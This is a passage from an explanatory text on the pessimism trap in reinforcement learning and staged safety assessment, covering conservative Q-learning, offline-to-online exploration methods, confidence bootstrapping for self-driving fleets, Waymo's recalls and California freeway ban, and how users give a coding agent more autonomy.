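Researchers have therefore tried to automate the helper. AutoSERL, the method in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses one successful demonstration to guide a robot. On five of six tasks, it took no longer than HIL-SERL to reach 100% success. *UniIntervene* (2026) presents a program that detects unproductive exploration and steers the robot back towards more promising states. The program cut human interventions by 57% compared with earlier methods.

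*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared these systems with a newer one in five tasks on a real robot arm, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel.

| Method | Training steps under human control | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.03% | 83.67% |
| AutoSERL | 14.29% | 73.67% |
| UniIntervene | 18.84% | 83.67% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 89.67% |

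Each success rate comes from 300 trials, so the gap between the best two results is 18 successes. The difference in human control is much larger. Training with UniIntervene++ took between 29 and 131 minutes per task, and human control for 0.77% of a two-hour run is less than a minute. Someone still had to stay nearby to stop the robot in an emergency, and the 0.77% leaves out that time.

Automated help also accounted for most of the saving. On average, a person or a helper program still controlled the arm for 56% of the training steps. One helper steered the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration. The other followed a plan written for the task, with steps such as reopening the gripper and trying again. When Lin and colleagues removed the second helper, the robot failed every test on both tasks they checked. Much of the human labour had therefore moved from controlling the arm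 to writing the plan. Writing a plan is practical for inserting a plug but harder for a robot that may encounter anything in a busy building.

Reliable help can also create a pessimism trap. UniIntervene++ learns which controller to use by comparing the controllers' results. Early in training, the helpers succeed and the robot's own policy fails, so the system could learn to call a helper every time. The policy would then have few chances to act, and the system would not detect any improvement in the policy. Lin and colleagues prevent this by regularly forcing a period without assistance. The robot passes if it makes enough progress and stays close enough to the demonstrated path. Several passes in a row lengthen the next unassisted period, and unsafe behaviour shortens it.

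On one task, moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%. Lin and colleagues did not test the system without the unassisted periods, so their results don't show how much of this change the periods caused. But the periods do provide evidence of how well the robot does alone, which the helpers' successes cannot.

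## How should an agent trained on recorded data begin to explore?

The delivery robot could start work on its first morning because it had a week of records, and many real systems also start with recorded data. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) gives the example of a hospital's heating and cooling. A program could learn a reasonable policy from logs of the existing controls, but those controls probably waste energy. To find a better policy, the program has to try settings that the logs don't cover while keeping patients and staff comfortable.

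Pessimism is sound while the program has only the logs, because nothing can correct an overestimate before it shapes the final policy. Once the program controls the heating, trials can correct overestimates, but underestimates tend to last, as in the hot stove effect, because the program avoids the actions that would correct them. For this reason, the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes optimism as the standard strategy online and as counterproductive offline.

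### Conservative Q-learning

The Q-value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. A neural network can learn Q-values from recorded data by making each one match the recorded reward plus the Q-value of the policy's next action. If the data doesn't include that next action, its Q-value is a guess. Because the policy picks the actions with the highest Q-values, it tends to pick actions whose Q-values were guessed too high.

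Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = prediction error + c × (average Q-value of the policy's actions − average Q-value of the recorded actions)

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy chooses the same actions as the record, the two averages cancel. If it prefers an unrecorded action, training lowers that action's Q-value, usually until the policy stops choosing it.

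On many benchmark tasks, Kumar and colleagues' method earned two to five times as much reward as earlier ones. They proved that with a large enough c, the average Q-value of the policy's actions is no higher than their true value. They also showed that the c needed for this guarantee shrinks as data accumulate. An agent that keeps its original c while it gathers new data is therefore more pessimistic than the guarantee requires.

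### What the low estimates do later

Suppose the western route is worth −6 to the delivery robot, but conservative training has pushed the route's Q-value down to −20. A detour through the loading bay is worth −12 and has a Q-value of −25. The robot correctly goes west. Then it starts to explore, tries the loading bay and raises that Q-value to −12. If the western route's Q-value is still near −20, the robot switches to the slower route and does worse than it did before exploring.

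*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports this "unlearning" in a simulated robot that picked up and placed objects. The robot's success rate fell when it began to act, then recovered while its Q-values rose to a realistic level.

Their remedy, Cal-QL, stops the penalty from pushing Q-values below the value of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the records. If the recorded trips averaged −7, the penalty would not push the western route's value below −7, so the loading bay, at −12, would not look better than the western route. Cal-QL outperformed the earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks.

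Low value estimates can also slow learning without a sudden fall in performance, and they can arise without an explicit penalty. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a value network kept from offline training continued to give low Q-values online, while a new network's Q-values rose quickly and were more accurate. The paper attributes the low values to the many poor attempts in the recorded data, whose low returns spread through the old network's estimates.

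In *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that a pretrained agent can perform worse than one that starts from scratch with the same records. They added a second value network and trained it on the records and some new experience before the policy began to change. This improved performance by an average of 30% on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for simulated robots.

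### An exploration budget

Sentenac and colleagues proved that the lower-bound rule's regret can grow in proportion to the length of the run. To avoid this, they designed an algorithm called OTO (offline-to-online), which gives the agent a budget for exploration. Playing the option with the highest lower bound adds to the budget, and trying a doubtful option usually draws on it.

The size of each contribution depends on

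β = (sum of √mᵢ / m) × √(2 log(K/δ))

where mᵢ is the number of recorded trials of option i, m is the total, K is the number of options and δ is the allowed chance of error for each bound. β limits how far the lower-bound rule can fall short, per round, of the recorded policy, which chooses each option as often as the record does. The designer also picks a constant, α, that controls how freely the agent explores. OTO then works as follows:

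1. Before the first round, the agent sets a benchmark equal to the highest lower bound in the record minus αβ.
2. In each round, it finds the option with the highest upper bound and the option with the highest lower bound.
3. It adds up the lower bounds of all its exploratory choices so far, including the one it is considering, and subtracts the benchmark for each.
4. It adds αβ for every round in which it has played the lower-bound choice and for every round still to come.
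5. If the total is positive, it plays the upper-bound choice. Otherwise it plays the lower-bound choice.

Because the total includes future rounds, an agent that knows how many rounds it will run can explore at the start, when the information is most useful, and make up for it with safe choices later. An agent that doesn't know starts by assuming two rounds and doubles its estimate each time it reaches that number, so it explores in bursts.

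### A ten-round run

The agent in the earlier example has 1,000 trials of option A, averaging 0.5, and four trials of option B, averaging 0.7. A's lower bound is 0.457 and B's is 0.021, so an agent following the lower-bound rule will play A forever. With δ at 0.05 and α at 1, β is 0.091 and the benchmark is 0.366. We assume there are ten rounds and B gives a reward of exactly 0.7 each time.

| Round | B's lower bound | Shortfall from trying B, this round included | Credit for safe rounds | Budget | Choice |
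|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.345 | 0.819 | 0.474 | B |
| 2 | 0.093 | 0.547 | 0.728 | 0.181 | B |
| 3 | 0.146 | 0.662 | 0.637 | −0.025 | A |

After that the agent plays A to the end. Each safe round was already in the budget as a future round, so playing it adds nothing new. Longer runs allow more exploration:

| Rounds | B's payoff | Trials of B | Result compared with always playing A |
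|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 2 | +0.4 |
| 15 | 0.7 | 15 | +3 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 1,000 | +200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 44 | −8.8 |

With 15 rounds and a payoff of 0.7, B's lower bound rises fast enough to keep the budget positive, and the agent escapes the trap. With a payoff of 0.3, the budget runs out after three trials. In the 1,000-round run, the budget never runs out, and the agent stops choosing B because B's upper bound falls below A's.

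OTO behaves like the lower-bound rule when α is small, with the two identical at zero, and like the optimistic rule when α is large. In the example, an agent with α at 1 tries B at least once if the run has five rounds or more. With α at 0.2, it tries B only if the run has at least 24 rounds. Values between 0.1 and 1 worked best in Sentenac and colleagues' experiments.

### How much the agent can lose

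Sentenac and colleagues prove that the agent loses at most (1 + α)β per round relative to the recorded policy, or (1 + 2α)β if it doesn't know the length of the run. The lower-bound rule loses at most about β. In the example, exploration therefore raises the maximum loss per round from about 0.09 to 0.18.

Measured against the best option, OTO's regret is at most about what the optimistic rule could lose, plus a cost for keeping to the budget. That cost is proportional to

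K × log(K/δ) / (αβ)

and does not grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the agent cannot stay trapped indefinitely. A smaller α improves the limit against the recorded policy and worsens this one. A longer record has the same effect, because it makes β smaller and the agent earns its budget more slowly.

The second limit is loose. In the example it is about 975 points, and an agent that always played A would take nearly 5,000 rounds to lose that much. The example's δ is also too large for a real guarantee, because the chance that some bound fails can be as high as 2δ times the number of rounds. Sentenac and colleagues set δ to 1/T² in their experiments with a known number of rounds, T, which widens all the margins.

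One test of OTO used 20 options, ten with 200 recorded trials each and ten with none. When all the untried options were poor, OTO explored briefly and then kept to the recorded ones. When one untried option was the best of all, OTO kept exploring in a run of 2,000 rounds and did much better than the lower-bound rule. In a run of 200 rounds, it returned to the recorded options before it had explored enough to benefit.

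A test with real advertising data shows why an agent may need to explore even when it has many records. A prediction model chose which of ten advertisements to show, and its choices produced the records for training and testing new models. On these records, the old model's error score was 0.666 and a new model's was 0.566. On a fair sample of advertisements, the old model's was 0.394 and the new model's was 0.640. A company that trusted its records would have switched to the worse model. OTO instead tested the models in use. Over both 3,000 and 300,000 rounds, it earned close to what the better of the optimistic and lower-bound rules earned.

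*Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) extends the idea to options that share measurable features, so trying one option also provides information about others. The budget counts only reward the agent has already secured, so the agent may have to play safe before it explores. The regret limits depend on the number of features rather than options, which helps when there are thousands of options and few features.

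### Whether to trust the policy or the records

Neural networks do not provide dependable lower bounds, so designers of deep learning systems use cruder controls. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple rule for choosing among them. If the pretrained policy performs better than the average of the records, the agent should stay close to that policy. If it performs worse, the agent should keep training on the records. If the two are about equal, the choice should matter little.

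This rule predicted the better approach in 45 of 63 cases, and the opposite approach was better in 3. The cases covered 21 combinations of task and data from D4RL, each with three ways of pretraining.

| Pretrained policy compared with the records | Cases | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 32 | 24 |
| About equal | 8 | 2 |
| Worse | 23 | 19 |

The two approaches differed only slightly in six of the eight cases in the middle row, so the poor result there is less serious than it looks.

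Li, Ni and colleagues also tested whether an agent should keep its inherited pessimism. When the pretrained policy was better than the records, they compared two ways of staying close to it. One kept the offline penalty. The other dropped the penalty but had the agent collect 5,000 steps of new data with the pretrained policy before training resumed. Dropping the penalty worked better in 27 of the 32 cases. Keeping the penalty reduced early drops in performance but limited later improvement, so it was the better choice only when the policy was already close to the best possible.

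In 13 of the 23 cases where the pretrained policy was worse than the recorded behavior, an agent did better if it reset its network to random values and learned again from the old and new data together. Such an agent performs very badly at first, so this is an option only where early failures do little harm.

### Exploring from the end of a task

Wang and colleagues address the early drop in performance by limiting where in a task the agent may explore. They build on an earlier algorithm, Jump Start. In Jump Start, a guide policy from offline training controls most of each attempt, and an exploring policy takes over for the last step, where a mistake leaves less time for things to go wrong. If performance holds up, the exploring policy takes over earlier next time.

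In the original version, designers had to choose how much performance could vary before the handover point moved, and the best choice differed between tasks. A hospital can't tune this setting by trial and error on patients. Wang and colleagues' version, Automatic Jump Start, uses old and new data to estimate the combined policy's performance, and moves the handover point when the estimate justifies it.

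Researchers tested Automatic Jump Start on three simulated walking and running robots, using recorded data of three quality levels for each, and ran each of the nine combinations 15 times. Agents that kept a conservative learning rule avoided large drops in performance but improved slowly. Agents that switched to SAC, a standard online method, improved much more, but their performance first dropped severely. Agents using Automatic Jump Start improved about as much as those using SAC, and their performance dropped only slightly more than that of the conservative agents.

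The amount of exploration also adjusted to the quality of the starting policy. On one robot, the exploring policy's share of the steps grew quickly when the starting policy was mediocre. When the starting policy was nearly optimal, that share settled at fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps in each attempt.

Exploring backwards from the end could leave the delivery robot in its trap for a long time. The robot chooses between east and west at the first junction, and the exploring policy would reach that decision last. If the handover point stopped moving halfway along the western route, the robot might learn to park better outside the laboratory but would never try the corridor.

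*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents HiP3, a method that trains several policies offline with different degrees of pessimism and selects among them online according to the agent's current state.

### Replayed data and the conservative penalty

An agent that continues conservative Q-learning online usually keeps the penalty from its offline training and replays the old records alongside new data. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the penalty and the replayed records on four simulated tasks.

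Removing the records usually made success fall sharply at the start of online learning. The exception was a door-opening task, where the agent already had a low success rate. When the penalty was removed as well, final performance was as good or better on all four tasks. The agent's early protection therefore came mostly from replaying the records, while the penalty tended to hold it back later.

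An agent can't always keep its records, for example if the company that trained it won't share them. Cho and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, replaces them with a temporary tie to the pretrained policy. The agent chooses its policy to maximise

expected Q-value − b × difference from the pretrained policy

where b falls steadily to zero over the first 40,000 to 160,000 steps. ANCHOR also reduces the conservative penalty, or removes it completely on some tasks.

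The main experiment covered six tasks in which simulated robots worked in a kitchen, crossed a maze or handled objects. None of the methods could replay the records. WSRL, one of the methods in the comparison, first collects data with the pretrained policy and then learns without a penalty. The averages over the six tasks were:

| Method | Success before online learning | Largest fall in first 100,000 steps | Success after 400,000 steps |
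|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 45.7% | 11.7 points | 95.7% |
| WSRL | 45.0% | 36.7 points | 84.2% |
| Cal-QL | 44.3% | 34.5 points | 69.2% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 41.3% | 38.5 points | 61.7% |

On one kitchen task, conservative Q-learning began with 70% success, fell to zero and finished at 44%, so it performed worse after 400,000 steps of new experience than it had at the start. ANCHOR finished the same task at 100%. Cal-QL's average drop was only four points smaller than conservative Q-learning's, which suggests that correcting the scale of the Q-values gives limited protection without the old records.

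Cho and colleagues picked ANCHOR's best settings for each task but mostly used published settings for the other methods, so the comparison somewhat favours ANCHOR. Their tests of the tie itself are more direct. Without the tie, performance collapsed early on all three tasks they checked. With a permanent tie, the collapse was smaller, but the agent often improved less.

ANCHOR doesn't make an agent look for anything new. It failed to improve on the pretrained policy in a larger maze with rewards only at the goal, and it failed on a task where the pretrained policy almost never succeeded. The tie protects what an agent can already do, so an agent that needs to discover a distant, untried option still needs an incentive to try it.

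### One fatal trial

OTO's guarantee limits total reward lost but assumes that a bad trial affects only its own round. Suppose a single trial of option B could destroy the agent. In a run of 1,000 rounds, OTO would count 0.345 against its budget for the first trial and allow it immediately. If the trial were fatal, the agent would lose the 0.5 per round it could have earned from A in the other 999 rounds, or about 500 points. A larger budget would not help, because the agent could no longer play the safe rounds that were supposed to make up for the trial.

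The deep learning methods have the same limitation, and their protection rests mainly on experiments.

| Method | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning and Cal-QL | Overestimates of the policy's value |
| OTO | Total reward lost compared with the recorded policy |
| Automatic Jump Start | Falls in average performance |
| ANCHOR | Early falls in the success rate |
| Failure-Aware RL | Predicted chance of a serious failure in the next few steps |

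Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test ANCHOR under hard safety constraints. In Automatic Jump Start, a late mistake reduces reward only slightly on average, but a robot can fall down a lift shaft on the last metre of a trip as easily as on the first.

Only Failure-Aware RL, the system with a recovery policy that Li, Lei and colleagues tested on a robot arm, directly targets failures that need a person's help, including irreversible ones such as breaking a fragile object. In the real-robot tests, it reduced these failures by about three quarters. Its theorem concerns how fast the policy improves and does not limit the number of failures. SOOPER, which can use a policy from recorded data as its fallback, has a stronger guarantee, but only for the average cost of a trip.

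A budget is therefore suitable for choosing among options that the agent will survive, but another method has to identify those options. Once a technician had checked the east corridor for open shafts, OTO could decide how many deliveries to use to test whether the corridor was faster.

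## How do operators widen the conditions in which a system may work?

Suppose a technician has found the east corridor clear and the delivery robot's software would now route it that way. The robot may still have to stay in the west wing, because the building's safety officer allows it only where it has a good record. It has no record in the east wing, and it can't get one without permission to go there.

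Here the pessimism trap is in an organisation's rules, so changing the software won't remove it. A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it may work, such as places, speeds, weather and tasks. A self-driving car might have permission for city streets but not for freeways. It is reasonable to keep the car off freeways until someone shows that it is safe there, but much of the evidence would have to come from driving on freeways.

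Operators usually widen the domain in stages. They permit a little exposure to new conditions, watch what happens, and permit more if it goes well, much as an algorithm expands a certified safe set. The hard part is deciding how much safe operation justifies a given increase in exposure.

### How many safe miles are enough?

Suppose a car has driven n miles without a fatal crash. If every mile carries the same independent risk p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

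(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

About one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. If a self-driving system has driven a million miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence bound on its death rate is three per million miles, about 300 times the human average.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They calculated that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as the average human driver. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the requirement to about 435 million miles.

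Good evidence gathered before road testing can reduce the distance a car must drive to show that it is safe. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes an assessor who is already 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than the target. That assessor would need 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that the car meets the target. This is still far more than a test fleet can easily drive, and the assessor needs good grounds for the initial 90%.

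### Earning the next stage

Bishop and colleagues propose asking only how likely the fleet is to get through the next stage without a mishap. A mishap can be any event the assessor wants to avoid, such as a serious crash caused by the driving software. They call the process "confidence bootstrapping" because a little confidence justifies a little operation, which can then justify more of both.

In the simplest version, the assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous fault. If it has none, it will never cause a mishap. If it has one, nobody knows how often the fault will show, so the method assumes the least favourable frequency. Suppose the fleet has completed an amount of operation T without a mishap. The worst-case chance that it will complete a further k × T is the lowest value, over every x from 0 to 1, of

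[P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

where x is the chance that a faulty system would have got this far without a mishap. A frequent fault would probably have shown already, and a very rare one will probably stay hidden through the next stage too. The worst case lies in between.

For example, if P is 0.92 and k is 5, the lowest value is about 0.95, when x is about 0.69. A system with that fault would have had a 69% chance of a clean record so far, but only an 11% chance of keeping it to the end of the next stage. An assessor who wants 95% confidence can therefore permit a further five times as much operation as the fleet has already completed, an amount Bishop and colleagues call the confidence horizon.

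The clean record adds only limited confidence. To permit a hundred times as much operation as the fleet has completed, the assessor would have to start about 95% confident that the system had no fault, which is at least as much confidence as they want at the end.

### From one car to nine

Bishop and colleagues illustrate the method with a self-driving car that is about to start road tests. The assessor is 80% confident that it will have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that the next stage will be free of mishaps. These figures give a k of 3. Each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, so a car that meets the assumed limit has only about a 1% chance of an accident in its first 100 months. The calculation can therefore treat it as faultless for that long.

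| Month | Cars | Total car-months completed | Further car-months permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the operator then keeps the fleet at nine cars, the 39 car-months last for 4.3 months, and further clean driving extends the horizon.

The initial 80% chance that the car meets the limit also bounds the total risk across all stages. Within the first 100 car-months, the chance of any mishap is at most about 21%. This is the sum of the 20% chance that the car is worse than assumed and the roughly 1% chance of a mishap if it meets the limit. Expanding in stages keeps the fleet small while the doubt is greatest, and the operator can stop expanding at the first mishap.

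The first month has the least evidence behind it because no clean driving comes before it, so in the worst case its risk is the full 20%. The operator has to limit the possible harm another way, for instance by putting a person at the wheel who can take over.

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. With k at 5 and a fixed number of vehicles, one clean year supports another five. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, one clean year supports only about 1.45 more (√6 − 1). If production then quadruples after five years, the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes about three years to recover. Operators can soften the drop by increasing production gradually. In another example, five vehicles run for two years before mass production begins. Adding ten vehicles a month immediately cuts the horizon to ten months, while adding three a month for the first year keeps it above fifteen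 months.

The method cannot continue after a mishap, because a single one proves that the system isn't faultless and confidence drops to zero. That suits a vehicle in a mine or factory, which should never have a serious accident, but it is too strict for a large fleet on public roads. A car that averages one accident per 100 million kilometres still has about a 10% chance of having one in its first 10 million. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish an unlucky but acceptable car from a bad one. An operator who applied it strictly could therefore abandon a good system after one early accident and never collect the data that would show it was acceptable, an example of the hot stove effect.

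### Does a safe record count somewhere else?

An operator entering a new domain often has a long operating record from an earlier one. Assessors tend either to accept such a record in full or to ignore it, according to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), which shows how to give it partial credit.

Their example is a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. They divide its driving into scenarios, each a short sequence of events in traffic. Difficult conditions affect 14% of scenarios in winter and 9% in summer. The assessor begins with three beliefs:

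- There is an 80% chance that the car fails in at most one winter scenario in 10,000.
- There is an 80% chance that the same is true in summer.
- There is a 90% chance that summer is no more dangerous than winter.

The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, and with no winter record, the worst-case confidence in this claim is 0.844. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 0.899. By this calculation, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so the operator needs less testing in the new season, but still a good deal.

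More winter driving raises confidence by less and less, toward a ceiling that depends on the assessor's starting beliefs. The method also assumes that the car doesn't change.

The car in this example moves from a harder season to an easier one, but operators often want to expand into harder conditions, from streets to freeways or from dry roads to snow. An assessor could hardly claim to be 90% sure that snow is no more dangerous than dry roads, so the old record would count for less. For the delivery robot, the safety officer could give the west-wing record some weight in the east wing if a floor plan and a count of passers-by suggested that the east wing was no more dangerous.

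### What the log leaves out

Records also vary in detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that checks a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger, but some logs record a failure without distinguishing between the two.

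The missing detail makes no difference to the result until there is a failure, but then it can matter a great deal. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then a mistake. To return to 95% confidence, an assessor who ignores the type of mistake needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions, while one who takes it into account needs about 10 trillion. With weaker prior knowledge, no number of correct decisions would be enough.

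These are worst-case figures. They differ because a sceptic may believe that a good monitor would almost never miss a real danger, in which case even one miss is strong evidence that this monitor isn't good. An assessor whose log records only "one failure" can't draw that conclusion.

Salako and Muhammad also find that a very long clean record can be misleading. The usual formulas treat each decision as independent of the last. If the assessor has some doubt about this, worst-case confidence rises at first as correct decisions accumulate, but eventually falls back towards zero. Even a poor monitor can have a long run of successes if it stays in easy conditions. Similarly, ten thousand clean trips through an empty corridor at night would be weak evidence about how the delivery robot would perform there at lunchtime.

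### Waymo's expansion

Before Waymo opens its driverless taxi service to the public in a new city, it normally maps the streets and drives them with a trained person at the wheel. It then tests cars with nobody at the wheel, often carrying employees. The service opened in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began on a limited scale in Austin in 2024.

Waymo's fleet had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo reported a total of 271.3 million miles through the end of June 2026. The fleet averaged about 3.7 million miles a week over those nine months.

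Waymo compares its crashes on surface streets with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes whoever was at fault. Its published differences imply roughly these totals:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
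| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's mileage is close to the RAND figure, but the company does not yet report deaths separately because it considers the distance too short for a reliable comparison. The RAND figure assumes that no deaths occur and that every mile carries the same risk. Injuries are common enough to measure much sooner.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers. Its rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

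By the time the study came out in July 2026, the fleet had driven more than five times the distance the study covered. IIHS warned that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates.

Operators need a separate record for each new city. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) had no reported crashes in Atlanta but had driven too few miles there to compare itself with human drivers. By June 2026 it had driven 8.6 million miles in the Atlanta area and reported 87% fewer injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers. Waymo got this evidence from its public service and could not have got it from the earlier stages.

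### Freeways, a recall and a ban

Waymo began taking members of the public onto freeways in November 2025. By the following April, its cars had trouble with lanes closed for construction. Quartz (2026) reports one incident in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving in May. Regulators said one possible cause of the incidents was software that put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, so caution about one danger may have led cars into another.

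In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems, according to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) dates the remedy, a software update, to 16 June. Waymo later returned to the freeways, but on 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

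California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited repeated entries into construction zones, and that Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets too. Until then, Waymo had allowed freeway trips in five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Late in November, Hale (2026) reported in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that there was a further recall after cars entered closed lanes 11 times, and that no final remedy was available.

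The ban covers driverless testing as well as the public service, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) explains. It will stay in force until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo therefore can't use driverless trips on California freeways to show that it has fixed the problems.

This resembles the safety officer's rule, but the state was reacting to known failures that had recurred after an attempted repair. Waymo can also gather evidence by building mock closures on a test track and replaying recorded ones in simulation. It can presumably still drive on freeways with a person at the wheel, since the reported restriction covers only the permits for driverless testing and public service. The ban would become a trap if the state accepted only driverless freeway miles as proof.

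Crash statistics gave little warning of this problem. Waymo says the incidents on Highway 101 involved no collisions or injuries, so they would not have affected its crash rate. Total mileage is also a poor measure of experience with closures. Suppose a car meets an active closure once in every 10,000 freeway miles. Three million clean miles would include only about 300 closures, and by the 3/n rule the car could still mishandle 1% of them. At that rate, a fleet that met 100 closures a week would drive into about one a week.

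### What each stage can miss

| Stage | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Mapping and test tracks | Later changes to the road, and situations nobody thought to stage |
| Driving with a person at the wheel | What the car would have done if the person had not stepped in |
| Driverless testing | Events too rare for a small fleet to meet, and other seasons |
| Public service | Faults that have not yet caused a crash, and faults that a software update introduces |

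When a safety driver brakes to avoid a possible accident, the operator can't observe whether it would have happened. Salako and Muhammad make the same point about automatic monitors, noting that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to use recorded data to estimate what would have happened without braking, and the estimate depends on their model of how other road users would have reacted.

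Faults that appear only in rare conditions can stay hidden even after a system enters public service. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo's May 2026 recall of cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. The cars could detect the water, so the fault lay in how they responded to it. A fleet can easily drive for months without meeting such a lane. Snow is a larger gap, because the 271 million miles in Waymo's crash comparison come from cities with no appreciable snowfall and so provide no direct evidence about it.

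Software updates raise another difficulty because they change the system whose driving produced the record. In September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* limits the recall to software that Waymo released from 20 August 2025 and before 5 November 2025. Those dates suggest that an update introduced the fault. The fleet had driven 127 million miles by the end of that September, most of them with earlier versions.

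Waymo's crash comparison pools all its releases, because splitting them up would leave too few miles for each. If one version stayed in use for eleven weeks and the fleet drove 3.7 million miles a week, that version would cover about 41 million miles. Even with no deaths, the 95% upper bound on its death rate would be about seven per 100 million miles, or seven times the human average.

Waymo therefore has to judge each version mainly by other means, and it assesses every candidate against a set of safety criteria before release. Bishop and colleagues note that an operator may keep counting the old record if it can show convincingly that the update did not make the system less safe, though showing this requires evidence from outside that record.

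### Young drivers on probation

Governments also license young drivers in stages. Under graduated licensing, a teenager first practises with an adult in the car. The teenager may then drive alone, but often not late at night or with several young passengers, and later gets a full licence.

In *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) compared US programmes that restricted both night driving and passengers with those that had none of the main elements of graduated licensing. Under the stricter programmes, the rate of fatal crashes was 26% lower among 16-year-olds but 12% higher among 18-year-olds. For ages 16 to 19 together, it was 3% lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The programmes may therefore have delayed some of the risk rather than removed it.

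At least two explanations are plausible. Teenagers who drive less at 16 and 17, and only in easier conditions, may have less useful experience when the restrictions end. Others may wait until 18, when many states no longer apply the restrictions, and start as complete beginners. The study doesn't show which matters more, and states with strict programmes may differ from the rest in other ways.

A self-driving car that has driven only on quiet freeways may still handle its first construction closure poorly. An operator that opens a new domain after six months, regardless of what the fleet has encountered, repeats the mistake of a rule that lifts restrictions at a set age. It would do better to require a set number of construction closures, night trips or wet-road trips first.

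### How users give software agents more freedom

Users of software agents also widen the operating domain, usually without a formal plan. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask for approval before it changes a file or runs a command, but the user can let it act without asking.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

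These figures do not show that good experiences caused the change. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, or may use the agent for safer work. The figures also do not show whether the extra freedom was justified.

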